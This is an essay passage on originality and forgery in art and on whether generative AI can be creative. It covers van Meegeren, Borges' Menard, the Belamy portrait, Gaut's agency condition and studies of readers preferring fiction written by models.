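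Van Meegeren did contribute something. Bredius wrote that no other Vermeer showed such feeling or such a profound understanding of the Bible story. If the painting had these qualities and no Vermeer did, they came from van Meegeren. Dutton makes the same point about the heavy-lidded, sunken eyes in the forgeries, which he finds insipid but which appear in no Vermeer. The picture is therefore unoriginal in its style but partly original in its faces, and calling the whole painting original or unoriginal hides this difference.

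### What the maker did

Dutton rejects the formalist argument with an example from music. Smith hears a recording of Liszt's *Transcendental Études* and is dazzled by the pianist's speed. Jones tells him that the pianist recorded the pieces at practice tempo and engineers sped them up. Smith's enthusiasm disappears, although the sound is the same. Dutton thinks this is reasonable, because Smith was admiring the pianist for playing that fast with ten fingers, which the pianist had not done.

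He extends this to every art. A painting is the result of a performance, even if nobody sees it, and to judge whether the performance succeeded we have to know what problem the painter faced. In fifteenth-century Italy, for instance, convention required a painter to give the Madonna a red robe and a blue cloak, which are hard to harmonise. Ghirlandaio made the cloak smaller and greyer, while Filippino Lippi completely covered the robe with it. Someone who sees only a pleasant arrangement of colours misses that each painter was solving a problem.

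On this view, a forgery is wrong because it misrepresents an achievement, and the wrong name on the label matters only for that reason. If scholars had credited a decent stanza by Shelley to Keats, the stanza would need little reappraisal, since the achievement is much the same. A pianist who announces an improvisation and then plays a piece she composed beforehand also misrepresents what she did, even though she has copied nobody and used her own name.

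Lessing and Dutton agree that van Meegeren achieved less than Vermeer, but disagree about whether this belongs to the aesthetic judgement of the painting. Only part of their disagreement is about the word "aesthetic", which Lessing reserves for beauty. Dutton borrows an example from John Dewey, in which an object that people admired as a primitive artefact turns out to be an accident of nature. People can still call it jagged or graceful, but not witty or economical, because those words describe how someone made it. Critics often use such words to describe what they think they see in a picture. A formalist who gave them up would have much less to say about art.

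### How knowing changes what people see

Nelson Goodman replies to the formalists differently. He accepts that aesthetic differences must be perceptible, but asks to whom and when. Suppose a visitor looks at a Vermeer and an excellent copy and cannot tell them apart. In passages quoted in *Goodman and Cavell on fakes* (Allesøe, 2018), Goodman gives three reasons why knowing which is which already matters to her. This knowledge is evidence that there may be a difference she can learn to see. It makes looking at the pictures now a kind of training. It also changes how she looks at them, because she compares details she would otherwise have ignored.

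Goodman also explains how experts could be fooled by pictures that laypeople now easily recognise as van Meegeren's. An expert judges a new picture by comparing it with the accepted works, which Goodman calls a precedent class. When the *Supper at Emmaus* appeared, experts could compare it only with genuine Vermeers, because no van Meegeren forgeries were known. Once they accepted it, it joined the class, so the next forgery had only to resemble a set that already included a van Meegeren. Dutton thinks this is how the later forgeries could get steadily worse without anyone objecting. After van Meegeren confessed, scholars moved the forgeries from Vermeer's class into a separate one, and their resemblance to one another became obvious.

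This is a good account of the *Supper at Emmaus*, where there were visible differences to learn. It works less well for an atom-for-atom copy, where no amount of training would reveal a difference. Goodman would then have to rely on the change in how people look at the picture. Allesøe objects that Goodman's account is about classifying pictures correctly, which is an archivist's job, and does not explain why the difference is aesthetic. But Goodman doesn't assume that the forgery must be the worse picture. Museum Boijmans Van Beuningen's *The men at Emmaus* reports that van Meegeren's painting, which the Rotterdam museum still owns, is one of its visitors' favourites.

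### The same words in 1605 and the 1930s

The narrator of *Pierre Menard, author of the Quixote* (Borges, 1939) describes the work of Menard, a French writer who has recently died. Menard wanted to write pages that would match those of Cervantes's *Don Quixote* word for word, without transcribing them. His first plan was to become Cervantes by learning Spanish well, returning to the Catholic faith, fighting the Moors and Turks, and forgetting European history after 1602. He gave this up and tried to arrive at the same words while remaining Menard. After years of work and thousands of discarded pages, he had two chapters and part of a third.

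The narrator prefers Menard's version. Both texts contain the phrase "truth, whose mother is history", which he considers only a rhetorical compliment to history when Cervantes writes it. He finds it an astonishing idea from Menard, a contemporary of the pragmatist philosopher William James, because it makes history the origin of truth rather than an inquiry into it. He also finds Menard's Spanish archaic and a little affected, whereas Cervantes wrote the ordinary Spanish of his time.

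Borges was joking, but the philosopher Arthur Danto took the comparison seriously. Menard's *Quixote* is archaic in style and Cervantes's is not. The same work cannot be both, so there must be two works with the same words. For Danto, a work's place in history and its relation to its author are part of its identity. He called Menard's an "extremely original work", in a passage that Dapía quotes, and thought it would be hard to find a predecessor for it in all literature. The philosopher David Lewis reached a similar conclusion by treating a fiction as a story that someone tells on a particular occasion, so that Menard tells a different fiction when he tells the story again.

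Goodman and Catherine Elgin reply that there is one text and one work, and that Cervantes is its author. According to *Hugh Kenner and the Origin of the Work of Art*, they take a text to be a particular arrangement of letters, spaces and punctuation in a language. The properties that Danto assigns to a second work belong instead to a second interpretation of the first. A work can have correct interpretations that its author could not have understood, such as a Freudian reading of *Hamlet*. On this view, Menard was an inventive reader who mistook himself for a writer. Goodman and Elgin accept that, by the same reasoning, monkeys or a machine that typed a text before anyone else would be its author, even though the monkeys or machine could not understand it.

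Their reply handles Menard well, because readers can read Cervantes's own page as if a pragmatist had written it. It handles less well an example in a note to *Works, Texts, and Contexts* (Davies, 1991). Several poets are writing short poems at the same time, and two happen to produce the same text. Davies contrasts this with one poet whose keyboard is connected to two printers. He counts two works in the first case and one in the second, while Goodman and Elgin must count one in both. They also have trouble naming the work's author in the first case, since neither poet was first and it would be odd to say that either had merely interpreted the other's poem.

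### Whether Menard copied

Danto's view and Goodman and Elgin's are about how many works there are, and neither settles whether Menard copied. *Can Pierre Menard be the author of Don Quixote?* reports an objection by the philosopher Michael Wreen, who points out that Menard had read *Don Quixote* and meant to produce a text identical to it. The objection is serious under the definition of copying used here, because Menard's pages resemble Cervantes's and he would never have aimed at those words without Cervantes's book.

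The critic Hugh Kenner found it hard to imagine what Menard was doing. Suppose one of the discarded drafts read "truth, whose father is history". To know that "father" was wrong, Menard had to check it against Cervantes, and if he then corrected it, he was copying. If he never checked, it is unclear how he could have been trying to match the book. So Menard is the famous example of a match without copying, but a poor one. The two poets are a better example, and AlphaGo Zero's corner sequences are a real one.

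So a work can differ from every earlier work and still take its style from one of them, and two works can be identical although neither maker copied the other. Comparing the works alone can't settle whether one is a copy or an original, but it can provide strong evidence. Two long texts will almost never match by chance, which is why nobody doubts that Llama's *Harry Potter* text came from the books. A match is still only evidence of how a text was made, and other facts about how it was made can outweigh it.

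### Generated pictures and texts under different labels

A generator with an adapter trained on Monet's paintings might produce a picture of a railway bridge. We can find out whether Monet ever painted this composition, and whether the picture is beautiful, by looking at it and at his works. We can measure the novelty of a text in a similar way. But whether the generator copied his style depends on its training data. An identical picture would not be a copy if it came from a program that had never processed a Monet, such as Abrahamsen and Yao's, though such a program is unlikely to produce one.

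Whether the picture is a forgery depends on what its owner says about it. If she sells it as a lost Monet, she does what van Meegeren did. If she exhibits it as a painting she made by hand, she is more like the pianist with the rehearsed improvisation, because she claims the wrong achievement under her own name. If she labels it as the output of a generator trained on Monet, she misrepresents nothing, but the style is still copied.

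The Next Rembrandt, a project that Microsoft and its partners presented in 2016, had such a label. According to *The Work of Art in the Age of Automated Production*, the team extracted 150 gigabytes of data from Rembrandt's paintings and used them to generate a new one. Like the *Supper at Emmaus*, the result was a new picture in an old master's style, and it was no more original by Lessing's standard. Dutton says that van Meegeren's real accomplishment was to imitate seventeenth-century painting effectively in the twentieth, and that it was "far from negligible". The engineers could claim a similar accomplishment without having to deceive anyone.

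The same is true of texts. If a language model produces a long sentence that also appears in a novel, and the novel was in its training data, the novel probably explains the match. If the model had no access to the novel, it is like one of Davies's poets, even though the sentence is the same.

Unlabelled generated pictures could also do the kind of damage Goodman describes. If enough generated Monets entered catalogues as genuine, experts would compare new finds with generated Monets as well as real ones, and the next generated Monet would look more convincing. Labelling generated pictures gives people a better chance of learning to recognise them.

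A reader who loved a poem and then learns that a model wrote it may feel as Smith did about the recording. This does not show that the poem is bad. Negrich retells Kant's example of guests who enjoy a nightingale's song until they learn that a boy is imitating it, and then stop listening. The admirers of Dewey's artefact had the opposite disappointment, because they learned that it had no human maker. In each case people had valued something partly for an origin it didn't have, and they can reasonably value it less without having been wrong about how it sounded or looked.

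### What a model could achieve, and for whom

When Dutton presented his argument at a conference, the philosopher Kendall Walton said that if God is as powerful as people suppose, making the Grand Canyon was hardly an achievement, because it was too easy, like the sped-up Liszt. Speed is a poor measure of difficulty, so it doesn't settle whether the same applies to a generator that makes a picture in seconds. A pianist also needs only minutes to play an étude after many years of practice. It makes more sense to judge the achievement by how far the result goes beyond what its maker started with. A Monet-like bridge goes only a little beyond an adapter's training data. A style that was not in the data and that other artists took up would go much further, and would also meet Lessing's demand for a place in the history of art.

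AlphaGo's move 37 comes closer to this than any of the generated pictures, because it departed from human play and professionals have since learned from such programs. But a game of Go has a winner, whereas people might need decades to decide whether a generated style of painting was an achievement or only a curiosity.

It is also unclear who would deserve the credit. *The Work of Art in the Age of Automated Production* describes a traditional view of artistic work in which the artist has a vision, plans how to realise it and carries out the plan. For the *Mona Lisa*, Leonardo's planning included choosing twilight for the sittings. Someone who uses an image generator supplies much of the vision and some of the planning, but the machine carries out the plan. When an image made with Midjourney won first place for digital art at a state fine arts competition, critics asked whether a man who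 had only entered a prompt could be its creator. This criticism may be unfair, since some users spend a great deal of time refining their prompts and keep them secret. The traditional view also oversimplifies Leonardo's work, since he probably had apprentices to help him.

Dutton's remarks on recordings suggest a sensible way to divide the credit. He had no objection to engineers speeding up a piano recording, as long as listeners know they are hearing a collaboration, and he expected record covers to credit the engineers one day. The pictures in the style of Alan Kenny could carry similar credits. The way of shading landscapes is Kenny's, the choice of scene belongs to whoever wrote the prompt, and the method of learning a style from eleven paintings belongs to Ren and colleagues. The photographers supplied the images from which the generator learned to depict hills and houses. No person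 executed the particular picture, and its execution can be the model's achievement only if a model can be a maker.

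## The Portrait of Edmond de Belamy and whether creativity needs an agent

In October 2018, Christie's sold *Portrait of Edmond de Belamy*, a picture of a fictional man that is signed with a formula instead of a name. The winning bid was $350,000, against a high estimate of $10,000, and the buyer paid $432,500 including Christie's premium, according to Artnet News' *The First AI-Generated Portrait Ever Sold at Auction Shatters Expectations*. Obvious, the Paris collective behind the picture, had promoted it with the motto "creativity isn't only for humans". Many philosophers disagree because they accept the agency condition, which says that nothing is creative unless an agent produced it intentionally, and they deny that a generative model is an agent.

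### Two networks and a formula

Obvious used a generative adversarial network, which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into a picture. The critic, usually called the discriminator, receives either a generated picture or a real portrait and estimates the probability that it is real. Christie’s' *Obvious and the interface between art and artificial intelligence* quotes Hugo Caselles-Dupré, one of the three members of Obvious, who says that they used 15,000 portraits from the fourteenth to the twentieth century. The formula on the canvas describes the contest between the networks:

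min over *G*, max over *D*: average of log *D*(*x*) + average of log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*)))

Here *x* is a real portrait, *z* is a list of random numbers, *G*(*z*) is the picture the generator makes from them, and *D* is the critic's estimate of the probability that a picture is real. Suppose the critic gives a real portrait 0.9 and a generated one 0.2. The sum is log 0.9 + log 0.8, or about −0.33. Training the critic pushes this sum up towards 0, which it would reach if the critic were always certain and right. Training the generator pushes the sum down. If the critic gives the generator's next picture 0.7, the sum falls to about −1.31.

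The formula does not reward beauty or novelty. An ideal generator would make pictures that the critic could not tell from old portraits. But Edmond's face is indistinct, parts of the canvas are blank, and he is oddly off centre. Caselles-Dupré attributed the distortion to the critic being easier to fool than a human eye. The features that made the picture look new were therefore errors by the standard of its training, and people decided to keep them.

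### Who made the portrait?

*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) traces the many people who contributed to the portrait. The table gives the best case for each candidate.

| Candidate | Case for calling them the creator |
|---|---|
| Obvious | They invented the Belamy family, chose this picture, printed it, signed it and sold it. |
| Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old artist and programmer | Barrat wrote code for generating such portraits and had already published trained networks with similar output. |
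| Ian Goodfellow, and later Alec Radford, Luke Metz and Soumith Chintala | Goodfellow invented this kind of network, and the others designed the version that made the picture. |
| The painters of the training portraits | The look of the picture comes from their work. |
| The trained networks | They determined the image, and no person planned its details. |

Obvious's claim depends on how much of the work its members did themselves. Caselles-Dupré said they had not changed "a big percentage" of the code but had put a lot of effort into making it work, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Christie’s Is First to Sell Art Made by Artificial Intelligence*. Barrat suspected that Obvious had simply used one of the networks Barrat had trained and put online. Hyperallergic's *Christie's Sells "AI-Generated" Art for $432,500 As Controversy Swirls* describes an online exchange in which Caselles-Dupré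 asked Barrat for a higher-resolution version of the code and inquired about the trained networks. His interest in the networks doesn't establish that one of them produced the portrait.

In Bailey (2018), *The AI Art at Christie's Is Not What You Think*, Caselles-Dupré emphasises the physical print and the formula as Obvious's contribution, and calls the group's early talk of machine creativity "clumsy communication". Barrat points out that people chose the data, designed the network, trained it and selected from its output. This refutes the story that the machine worked alone, but it does not show that the machine contributed nothing creative. A pupil can write an original essay even if her teacher chose the books and the topic and picked her best draft.

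Epstein and colleagues also tested how people divide credit by describing an AI system to some participants as an artist's tool and to others as an artist itself. The second group gave less credit to the human artist and more to the algorithm's developer. If buyers and critics react the same way, Obvious's motto reduced the credit Obvious received. Both groups held the artist, who trains the algorithm, more responsible than the curator, who selects a picture and takes it to auction. If Barrat's suspicion is right, Obvious were only the curators. These experiments show that how people assign credit depends on how the AI is described, but they don't establish who deserves it.

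Copyright law gives a clearer answer than the public does. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, an American appeals court upheld a refusal to register a picture whose owner had named a machine as its only author. Moruzzi (2026), in *AI and the Responsibility-Bearing Status of Authorship*, argues that the law treats an author as someone who can answer for the work. The artist Andy Goldsworthy covered a wall with wet red earth and let it crack as it dried. A dry lakebed may crack similarly, but only Goldsworthy can explain why he chose that earth and that wall. He can answer for the work even though he did not plan each crack. Obvious could likewise count as the author of a picture whose details its members did not plan, if they made enough of the other choices. If nobody did, Moruzzi's account allows that the picture may have no author.

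Caselles-Dupré said that if the artist is whoever creates the image, it was the machine, and if the artist is whoever has the vision, it was Obvious. This leaves open whether the machine created the image the way a painter does, or only the way drying creates cracks.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's replies

Ada Lovelace gave the classic argument against machine originality in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. She thought it might still go beyond arithmetic and compose elaborate music, if someone could express the relations between musical notes in a suitable form. But its instructions would come from a person, who would presumably deserve the credit for anything original in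 the result.

Alan Turing replied to Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that she had described the machine she knew, and that it did not follow that no machine could learn. He answered the claim that a machine can never do anything really new by saying that nobody can be certain their own original work did not grow out of what they were taught or come from following well-known principles. He also rejected the claim that a machine can never surprise us, saying that machines often surprised him because he had not worked out everything that followed from his instructions.

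The reply about surprise is weak, because a thunderstorm or a long sum can also surprise us. Surprise shows only that the observer failed to predict something, which doesn't make the source original. Turing partly answered this by noting that if the surprise comes from a creative act in the observer's own mind, the same is true when a person or a book surprises us. But then surprise isn't evidence for either side. The reply about teaching is much better, because if having learned from others disqualifies machines, it disqualifies people too.

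Turing proposed writing a child machine, a simpler program than one that imitates an adult mind, and educating it, partly with rewards and punishments. He expected that its teacher would often know little about what was going on inside it.

Nobody at Obvious knew how to order a computer to paint a face, and neither did Barrat or Goodfellow. They supplied a procedure for adjusting weights, and the adjustments produced Edmond's generator, a network that could make faces. So Lovelace's claim that a machine does only what we know how to order it to do is false of such networks, though they execute every step of their arithmetic as programmed.

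A modern follower of Lovelace could say that only the source has changed, and that the network originates nothing that was not in the portraits. One can test this claim about recombination system by system. It is hard to maintain for AlphaGo Zero's new corner sequences, since the program had no human games to recombine. The agency condition concerns whether a system that produces something new deserves credit for it, and learning does not settle that question.

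### From pearls to the agency condition

Brainard, in *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, quotes three examples from the philosopher Berys Gaut. An oyster makes a beautiful new pearl, a tree grows an elegant canopy of leaves, and movements of the earth's crust produce a unique diamond. All three are new and valuable, which is all the standard definition requires, but Gaut thinks it obvious that neither the oyster, the tree nor the earth is creative. The argument continues as follows:

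1. Pearls and diamonds are new and valuable but not products of creativity.
2. What they lack is an agent who made them intentionally.
3. Therefore nothing is creative unless an agent made it intentionally.
4. Generative models do not act intentionally.
5. Therefore what they make is not creative.

Another of Gaut's examples supports the word "intentionally". Someone walking through a studio knocks over pots of paint, which spill onto a canvas and form a beautiful picture. She is an agent, but she was not creative, because she did not mean to make the picture. Dustin Stokes and Elliot Samuel Paul argue that intention matters because to call someone creative is to praise them, and nobody deserves praise for something they are not responsible for. Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026), in *Creativity in the Age of AI*, mention another argument by Paul and Stokes, that we would regard a possible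 world without agents as a world without creativity.

The fourth step is about how AI systems work, while the other premises are about the concept of creativity. The second premise is the most doubtful, because pearls form without an agent and also through a process that doesn't respond to their value. An oyster coats an irritant in the same substance whether or not anyone will admire the result. The examples therefore support a weaker condition equally well, that the process must be sensitive to the value of what it makes. A generative model may meet that condition, since developers can train it on people's preferences.

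Sensitivity does not require intention, however. Brainard gives the example of a houseplant, which grows towards a window neither by accident nor intentionally. *Extended Creativity* (2025) distinguishes three grades of agency, following the sociologists Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer. Causal agency is the capacity to have effects, contingent agency is the capacity to respond to context and choose among alternatives, and intentional agency is the capacity to act with a purpose. The oyster has causal agency, and a generator that responds to a prompt arguably has contingent agency. The pearl argument shows at most that causal agency is not enough for creativity, so defenders of the condition need the argument from praise to show that creativity requires intentional agency.

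### Gaut's flair

Gaut holds that a creative process must show flair, and he explains flair through four cases that lack it. Helliwell (2026) argues in *Can AI Create with flair?* that AI could meet each requirement.

| Process without flair | What it lacks | Why Helliwell thinks AI could have it |
|---|---|---|
| Spilled paint happens to form a picture | a relevant purpose | A trained network's output depends on what it learned as well as on chance. |
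| Someone mechanically tries every combination | understanding or skill | Networks acquire an ability through repeated practice. |
| Someone fills in a painting by numbers | judgement in applying rules | Training, and not a programmer, determines the rules for making the picture. |
| A chimpanzee paints until a trainer takes the picture away | the ability to evaluate the work | The critic network scores the generator's pictures. |

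Gaut himself rejects creative computers because of the second requirement. He relies on John Searle's argument that running a program is never sufficient for understanding. The objection is conceptual, so a better program would not answer it. Helliwell replies that Searle's argument is highly disputed, and that Gaut sometimes asks for "understanding or skill", so skill may be enough. A person can have one without the other, since a great athlete may be unable to explain what she does and a good coach may be unable to do what he explains. The reply is convincing for mechanical search, because skill, like understanding, distinguishes a painter from someone who tries every combination. Gaut counted the chess computer Deep Blue as a mechanical searcher. Helliwell finds AlphaGo harder to dismiss, because it selects which moves to examine.

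The fourth requirement is the hardest for Edmond to meet. The critic estimated whether a picture looked like a training portrait, not whether it was good, and once trained, a generator of this kind can make pictures without the critic. People then chose which pictures to keep, much as the chimpanzee's trainer decides when the painting is finished. Gaut allows luck to play a part in a creative process if someone uses it skilfully. By his standard, the people who saw that the distorted face was worth keeping have a better claim to flair than the network that produced it.

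This failing is specific to one design. Ahmed Elgammal's creative adversarial network also has a maker and a judge, but its objective favours pictures unlike those in its training data, and Elgammal reports that much of its output is abstract. A system could also generate several drafts, compare them with its task and discard the weak ones. Helliwell would still not call such a system creative on Gaut's account, which requires agency as well as flair. Helliwell thinks AI can act purposively but without intentions, and that its flair would therefore be of a kind that does not need an agent.

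### Dropping the condition, except for love letters

Pearson and colleagues agree that generative AI has no intentional agency, but they deny that creativity requires it. They propose to call an object creative if it is new, valuable and the product of a system that can consistently generate new and valuable things. The consistency requirement excludes the spilled paint, since nobody would expect the next spill to be as good. The definition includes generative models and, as they accept, may include evolution.

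Defenders of the condition often appeal to which things it sounds natural to call creative, so Pearson and colleagues counted how often "AI creates", "scientist creates" and "painter creates" appeared in books from 1900 to 2022 and in online news from 2010 to 2022. The frequency of "AI creates" rose sharply in books from about 2017 and also rose in the news. They infer that writers increasingly attribute creativity to AI.

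The counts are weak evidence for this. They include phrases such as "AI creates jobs" and "AI creates risks", where "creates" means "causes" and doesn't imply creativity. The phrase "AI creates" would also become more common if people wrote more about AI, even if nobody's opinion had changed. It would be better to measure how often writers who discuss AI call it creative, and to continue the count beyond 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. Pearson and colleagues acknowledge that some uses may be metaphorical, unreflective or ironic, and claim only that the trend gives reason to question the old intuitions.

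Their main argument is that we call people and things creative in order to identify and encourage reliable sources of new and valuable products, and that the agency condition no longer serves this purpose. It used to help because it stopped people from wasting a stipend on a painter who had only knocked over some pots of paint accidentally. Now, they argue, it discourages investment in AI systems that reliably produce new and valuable things, and reinforces a bias against work that people believe a machine made.

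But people can invest in a source without calling it creative, as pearl farmers do with oysters and mining companies do with diamond mines. Pearl farms are also a problem for the new definition, because they produce beautiful pearls quite consistently. Either pearls are not new enough to count, or Gaut's oyster is creative. The bias doesn't require a new definition either. If a label distorts people's judgement of a product, they can judge the product without the label and ask separately whether its maker was creative.

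The most persuasive part of Pearson and colleagues' proposal is the exceptions it allows. They would keep the agency condition for love letters and eulogies, which are valuable largely because someone meant them, and for some art, such as Van Gogh's, that people value as an expression of the artist's view of life. Psychologists who study human creativity also need the condition, as do lawyers deciding who is responsible for an ingenious fraud. But a cure for cancer would be just as good if a language model found it without meaning anything. This difference explains why people disagree so much about generated art, because some judge it as a picture and others as one person's message to another.

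### Creation without curiosity

Brainard defends the agency condition and adds that creativity requires curiosity, the desire to discover or understand something. Brainard compares two carpenters who each build a beautiful dollhouse. One follows a plan from a library book exactly. The other starts with a vague idea, tries things and finds out what she can make. Brainard thinks only the second is creative, because she is curious. On this view, language models are not curious, since they pursue nothing unless someone tells them to, and it does not matter to them what they learn.

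Brainard explicitly limits the claim to the language models of 2023 and does not deny that a future machine could be creative. Part of the argument is now outdated. Brainard follows the philosopher Monroe Beardsley in describing an artist as someone who tests each new idea against what she has already adopted. GPT-4 lacked the "inner dialogue" for this. It did not work through intermediate steps before it answered, or go back over an earlier answer unless a user asked. Current systems do both. Over a long task, an AI agent can write a plan, carry out part of it, test the result and replace what fails. An agent writing a novel can change the second chapter because of an idea that came up in the ninth.

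Such a system also has a better claim to flair than Edmond's generator, because it evaluates its own drafts against the task. A user still sets the task, but portrait painters also work on commission, and an agent on a long task sets many intermediate goals for itself.

Curiosity is harder to assess. Brainard mentions that ChatGPT denied having preferences, but this is poor evidence because developers influence how chatbots describe themselves. A system's behavior is better evidence. In the self-play experiment without natural data, rewarding the learner for extending what it had partly learned did much of what curiosity does for a child. Brainard could reply that the discoveries still did not matter to either network. That may be true, but better planning would not settle the question, because a system could search constantly for new information without caring about any of it.

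Brainard also argues that a maker must be able to appreciate what it makes. The philosopher Susan Wolf imagines learning that El Greco had an eye condition that made him insensitive to the elongated style of his figures. She thinks it would then be a mistake to praise him for what we see in them. Brainard applies this to a sonnet about cheese by ChatGPT, which cannot taste cheese. The argument is strong in this case but does not extend to every case. An AI agent that rewrites a program because the program failed a test responds to the same fault a human programmer would find. Whether that response counts as appreciation depends again on whether appreciation has to involve experience.

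### Modelling agency and having it

Thomson-Jones (2026), in *Rule-Bound Creativity and the Art of Artificial Intelligence*, offers an argument that does not depend on what current systems can do. It starts from an objection derived from Lovelace's, that computers cannot be creative because they run strictly by rules. Thomson-Jones replies that following rules does not prevent creativity, since some human artists work by strict rules. Georges Perec, for example, wrote a French novel without the letter *e*. But Thomson-Jones holds that creativity within rules requires agency, and that generative AI only appears to have it, because the rules that define such a system are rules for modelling certain functions of agency and cannot be rules for having it. If so, even a system that planned and revised for a month would only model agency in more detail.

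Whether a model of agency can also be an agent depends on what agency is. A simulated storm makes nothing wet, but a computer that works out chess moves really plays chess. If agency consists in pursuing a goal, choosing means and changing them when they fail, it is like chess, and systems that plan and revise already have some of it. If agency also requires consciousness, a model of it may be more like the storm. Pearson and colleagues define an intentional agent as one that acts on goals it consciously represents. On that definition, planning alone could never make a system an agent, and Thomson-Jones's conclusion would hold for any system that is not conscious. Edmond's generator is not an agent on either view, since it had no plan and could not revise a finished picture.

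## Readers comparing fiction by writers and by language models

Readers can compare a language model's fiction with human writers' fiction without deciding whether the model is an agent. If they don't know where a passage came from, they can judge only the text, as a formalist would want. The standard definition of creativity requires the text to be valuable and new. Researchers have measured value by asking readers which of two passages they prefer, and novelty by checking whether anyone has used the same sequences of words before.

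### Fifty authors and their imitators

For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon recruited 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes to imitate 50 well-known authors, including Annie Ernaux, Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Three writers imitated each author in passages of up to 450 words, for $75 a passage, with no deadline. They worked from 20 excerpts by the author, a description of the author's style, and a summary of what happens in another passage from the author's books. Three language models released in 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions.

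The researchers also fine-tuned, or further trained, a separate GPT-4o model on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each. They then trained each author's model to turn the descriptions back into the passages, leaving out the passage they would use for the test.

Readers saw one human and one generated passage without labels. Some chose the one they thought was better written. Others also saw a passage by the author being imitated and chose the imitation they thought was closer to it in style. The expert readers were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work. The general readers were 516 college graduates recruited online. The table shows how often each group chose the model's passage in 2025.

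| Readers | Question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Experts | better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers | better written | 57% | 70% |

The study reports these results mainly as odds ratios, which sound more dramatic than percentages. When experts judged style, they chose the fine-tuned model's passage about three times in four, which gives an odds ratio of 8.16. This is the odds of choosing the model's passage (74 to 26, or about 2.85) divided by the odds of choosing the human one (26 to 74, or about 0.35). The percentages for prompted models are calculated from the published ratios using the same arithmetic.

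General readers hardly agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was about 0.1 when they compared prompted models with writers, while the experts' was 0.58 on style and 0.41 on quality. The 57% is therefore an average over very different tastes and a poor guide to what any one reader will prefer.

Fine-tuning seems to have helped mainly by removing habits that experts recognise as a machine's, such as clichés. Pangram, a detector of generated text, identified 97% of the prompted models' passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, the more confidently Pangram classified a passage as generated, the less likely experts were to choose it. Perhaps they disliked the clichés, or recognised from them that a model had written the passage and marked it down for that. For experts, the comparison with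 prompted models was therefore not entirely blind.

The comparison with the fine-tuned models was not quite equal either, because those models had trained on everything an author published, while the writers had received only 20 excerpts. A writer who had spent a year reading Rushdie might have done better. Each fine-tuned model also contributed only one passage, so the experts' 58% is based on 30 generated texts. But both kinds of reader together preferred the model's writing for 28 of the 30 authors. The amount an author had published made little difference, although one model trained on two books by Tony Tulathimutte and another on 22 by Haruki Murakami.

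In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), some of the expert writers describe how it felt to learn that they had preferred the generated passages. The researchers call this experience an identity crisis because the writers lost confidence in their own idea of good writing.

General readers elsewhere have shown a similar but weaker preference. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a New York Times quiz from March 2026 in which more than 86,000 readers compared short passages and 54% preferred the AI's. Short passages may favour models. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) gave keen readers human and machine translations of 8,000 words from recent novels. The readers found the machine translation readable and hard to identify, but on the whole preferred the human one. The machine translation also varied more in quality within a single book. Translating is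 a different task from writing, but a novelist also has to sustain quality for much longer than 450 words.

### How much of the books was in the passages

The fine-tuned models' passages shared little wording with the authors' own. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured this with ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. "She walked home in the rain" and "She ran home through the rain" share four of their six words in the same order, which gives a score of 0.67. The generated passages scored between 0.16 and 0.23. These scores are low, since any two passages about the same events will share some names and common words in the same order.

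However, the researchers had replaced any passage that repeated the author's text word for word. They describe such cases as rare. The check was sensible because Llama could reproduce a whole novel, but it means the scores apply only to the passages readers saw, not to everything the models wrote.

The models did copy each author's style, in the same sense as the image generator that learned from about twenty paintings, and a summary gave them the events. In the Ernaux summary, the narrator's father attacks her mother one Sunday in June, the girl hears a scream from the cellar, and all three end up back in the kitchen. The experiment therefore tests how well a model can write a given scene in another author's style, not whether it could have thought of the scene.

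The human imitators took the same style and events. Chakrabarty and colleagues still see an important difference: "humans read; AI systems copy". AI systems do copy the training files, but that doesn't make the model's 450 words any more of a copy than the writer's.

Their economic argument is stronger. Fine-tuning a model on one author and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost a median of $81 in 2025, whereas the writers in the study would have charged $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The $81 does not include the considerable work of turning raw text into a novel. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on one author's books to imitate that author should not count as fair use, because the results could compete with the books. That competition would be the same if the model had learned exactly as a person does.

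### Counting new word sequences

A program can measure the novelty of a text by listing every sequence of *n* words in it, called an n-gram, and calculating what share of these sequences occurs nowhere in a reference corpus. The best reference corpus for testing a model is its own training data.

Suppose the corpus contains only two sentences, "The dog sat on the mat" and "The old man sat by the fire", and a model writes "The old dog sat by the fire". Every word is in the corpus, so its single-word novelty is 0%. Only one of its six pairs of neighbouring words, "old dog", is new (17%), but three of its five three-word sequences are new (60%), as are three of its four four-word sequences (75%). The same sentence can thus seem almost entirely derivative or mostly new, depending on the sequence length one chooses. Reversing the word order gives "Fire the by sat dog old the". This is what Kant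 called original nonsense, yet its novelty is 100% for pairs and all longer sequences.

In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether such novelty corresponds to what professional writers call creative. They used a more refined version, which scores how unexpected each word is after the longest run of preceding words that occurs in the corpus. Their corpora were the trillions of tokens used to train two open models called OLMo. Twenty-six writers closely read 50 passages of New Yorker fiction and 50 that the OLMo models had written from summaries of them. A phrase counted as creative only if the writers judged that it made sense, fitted the passage and seemed new.

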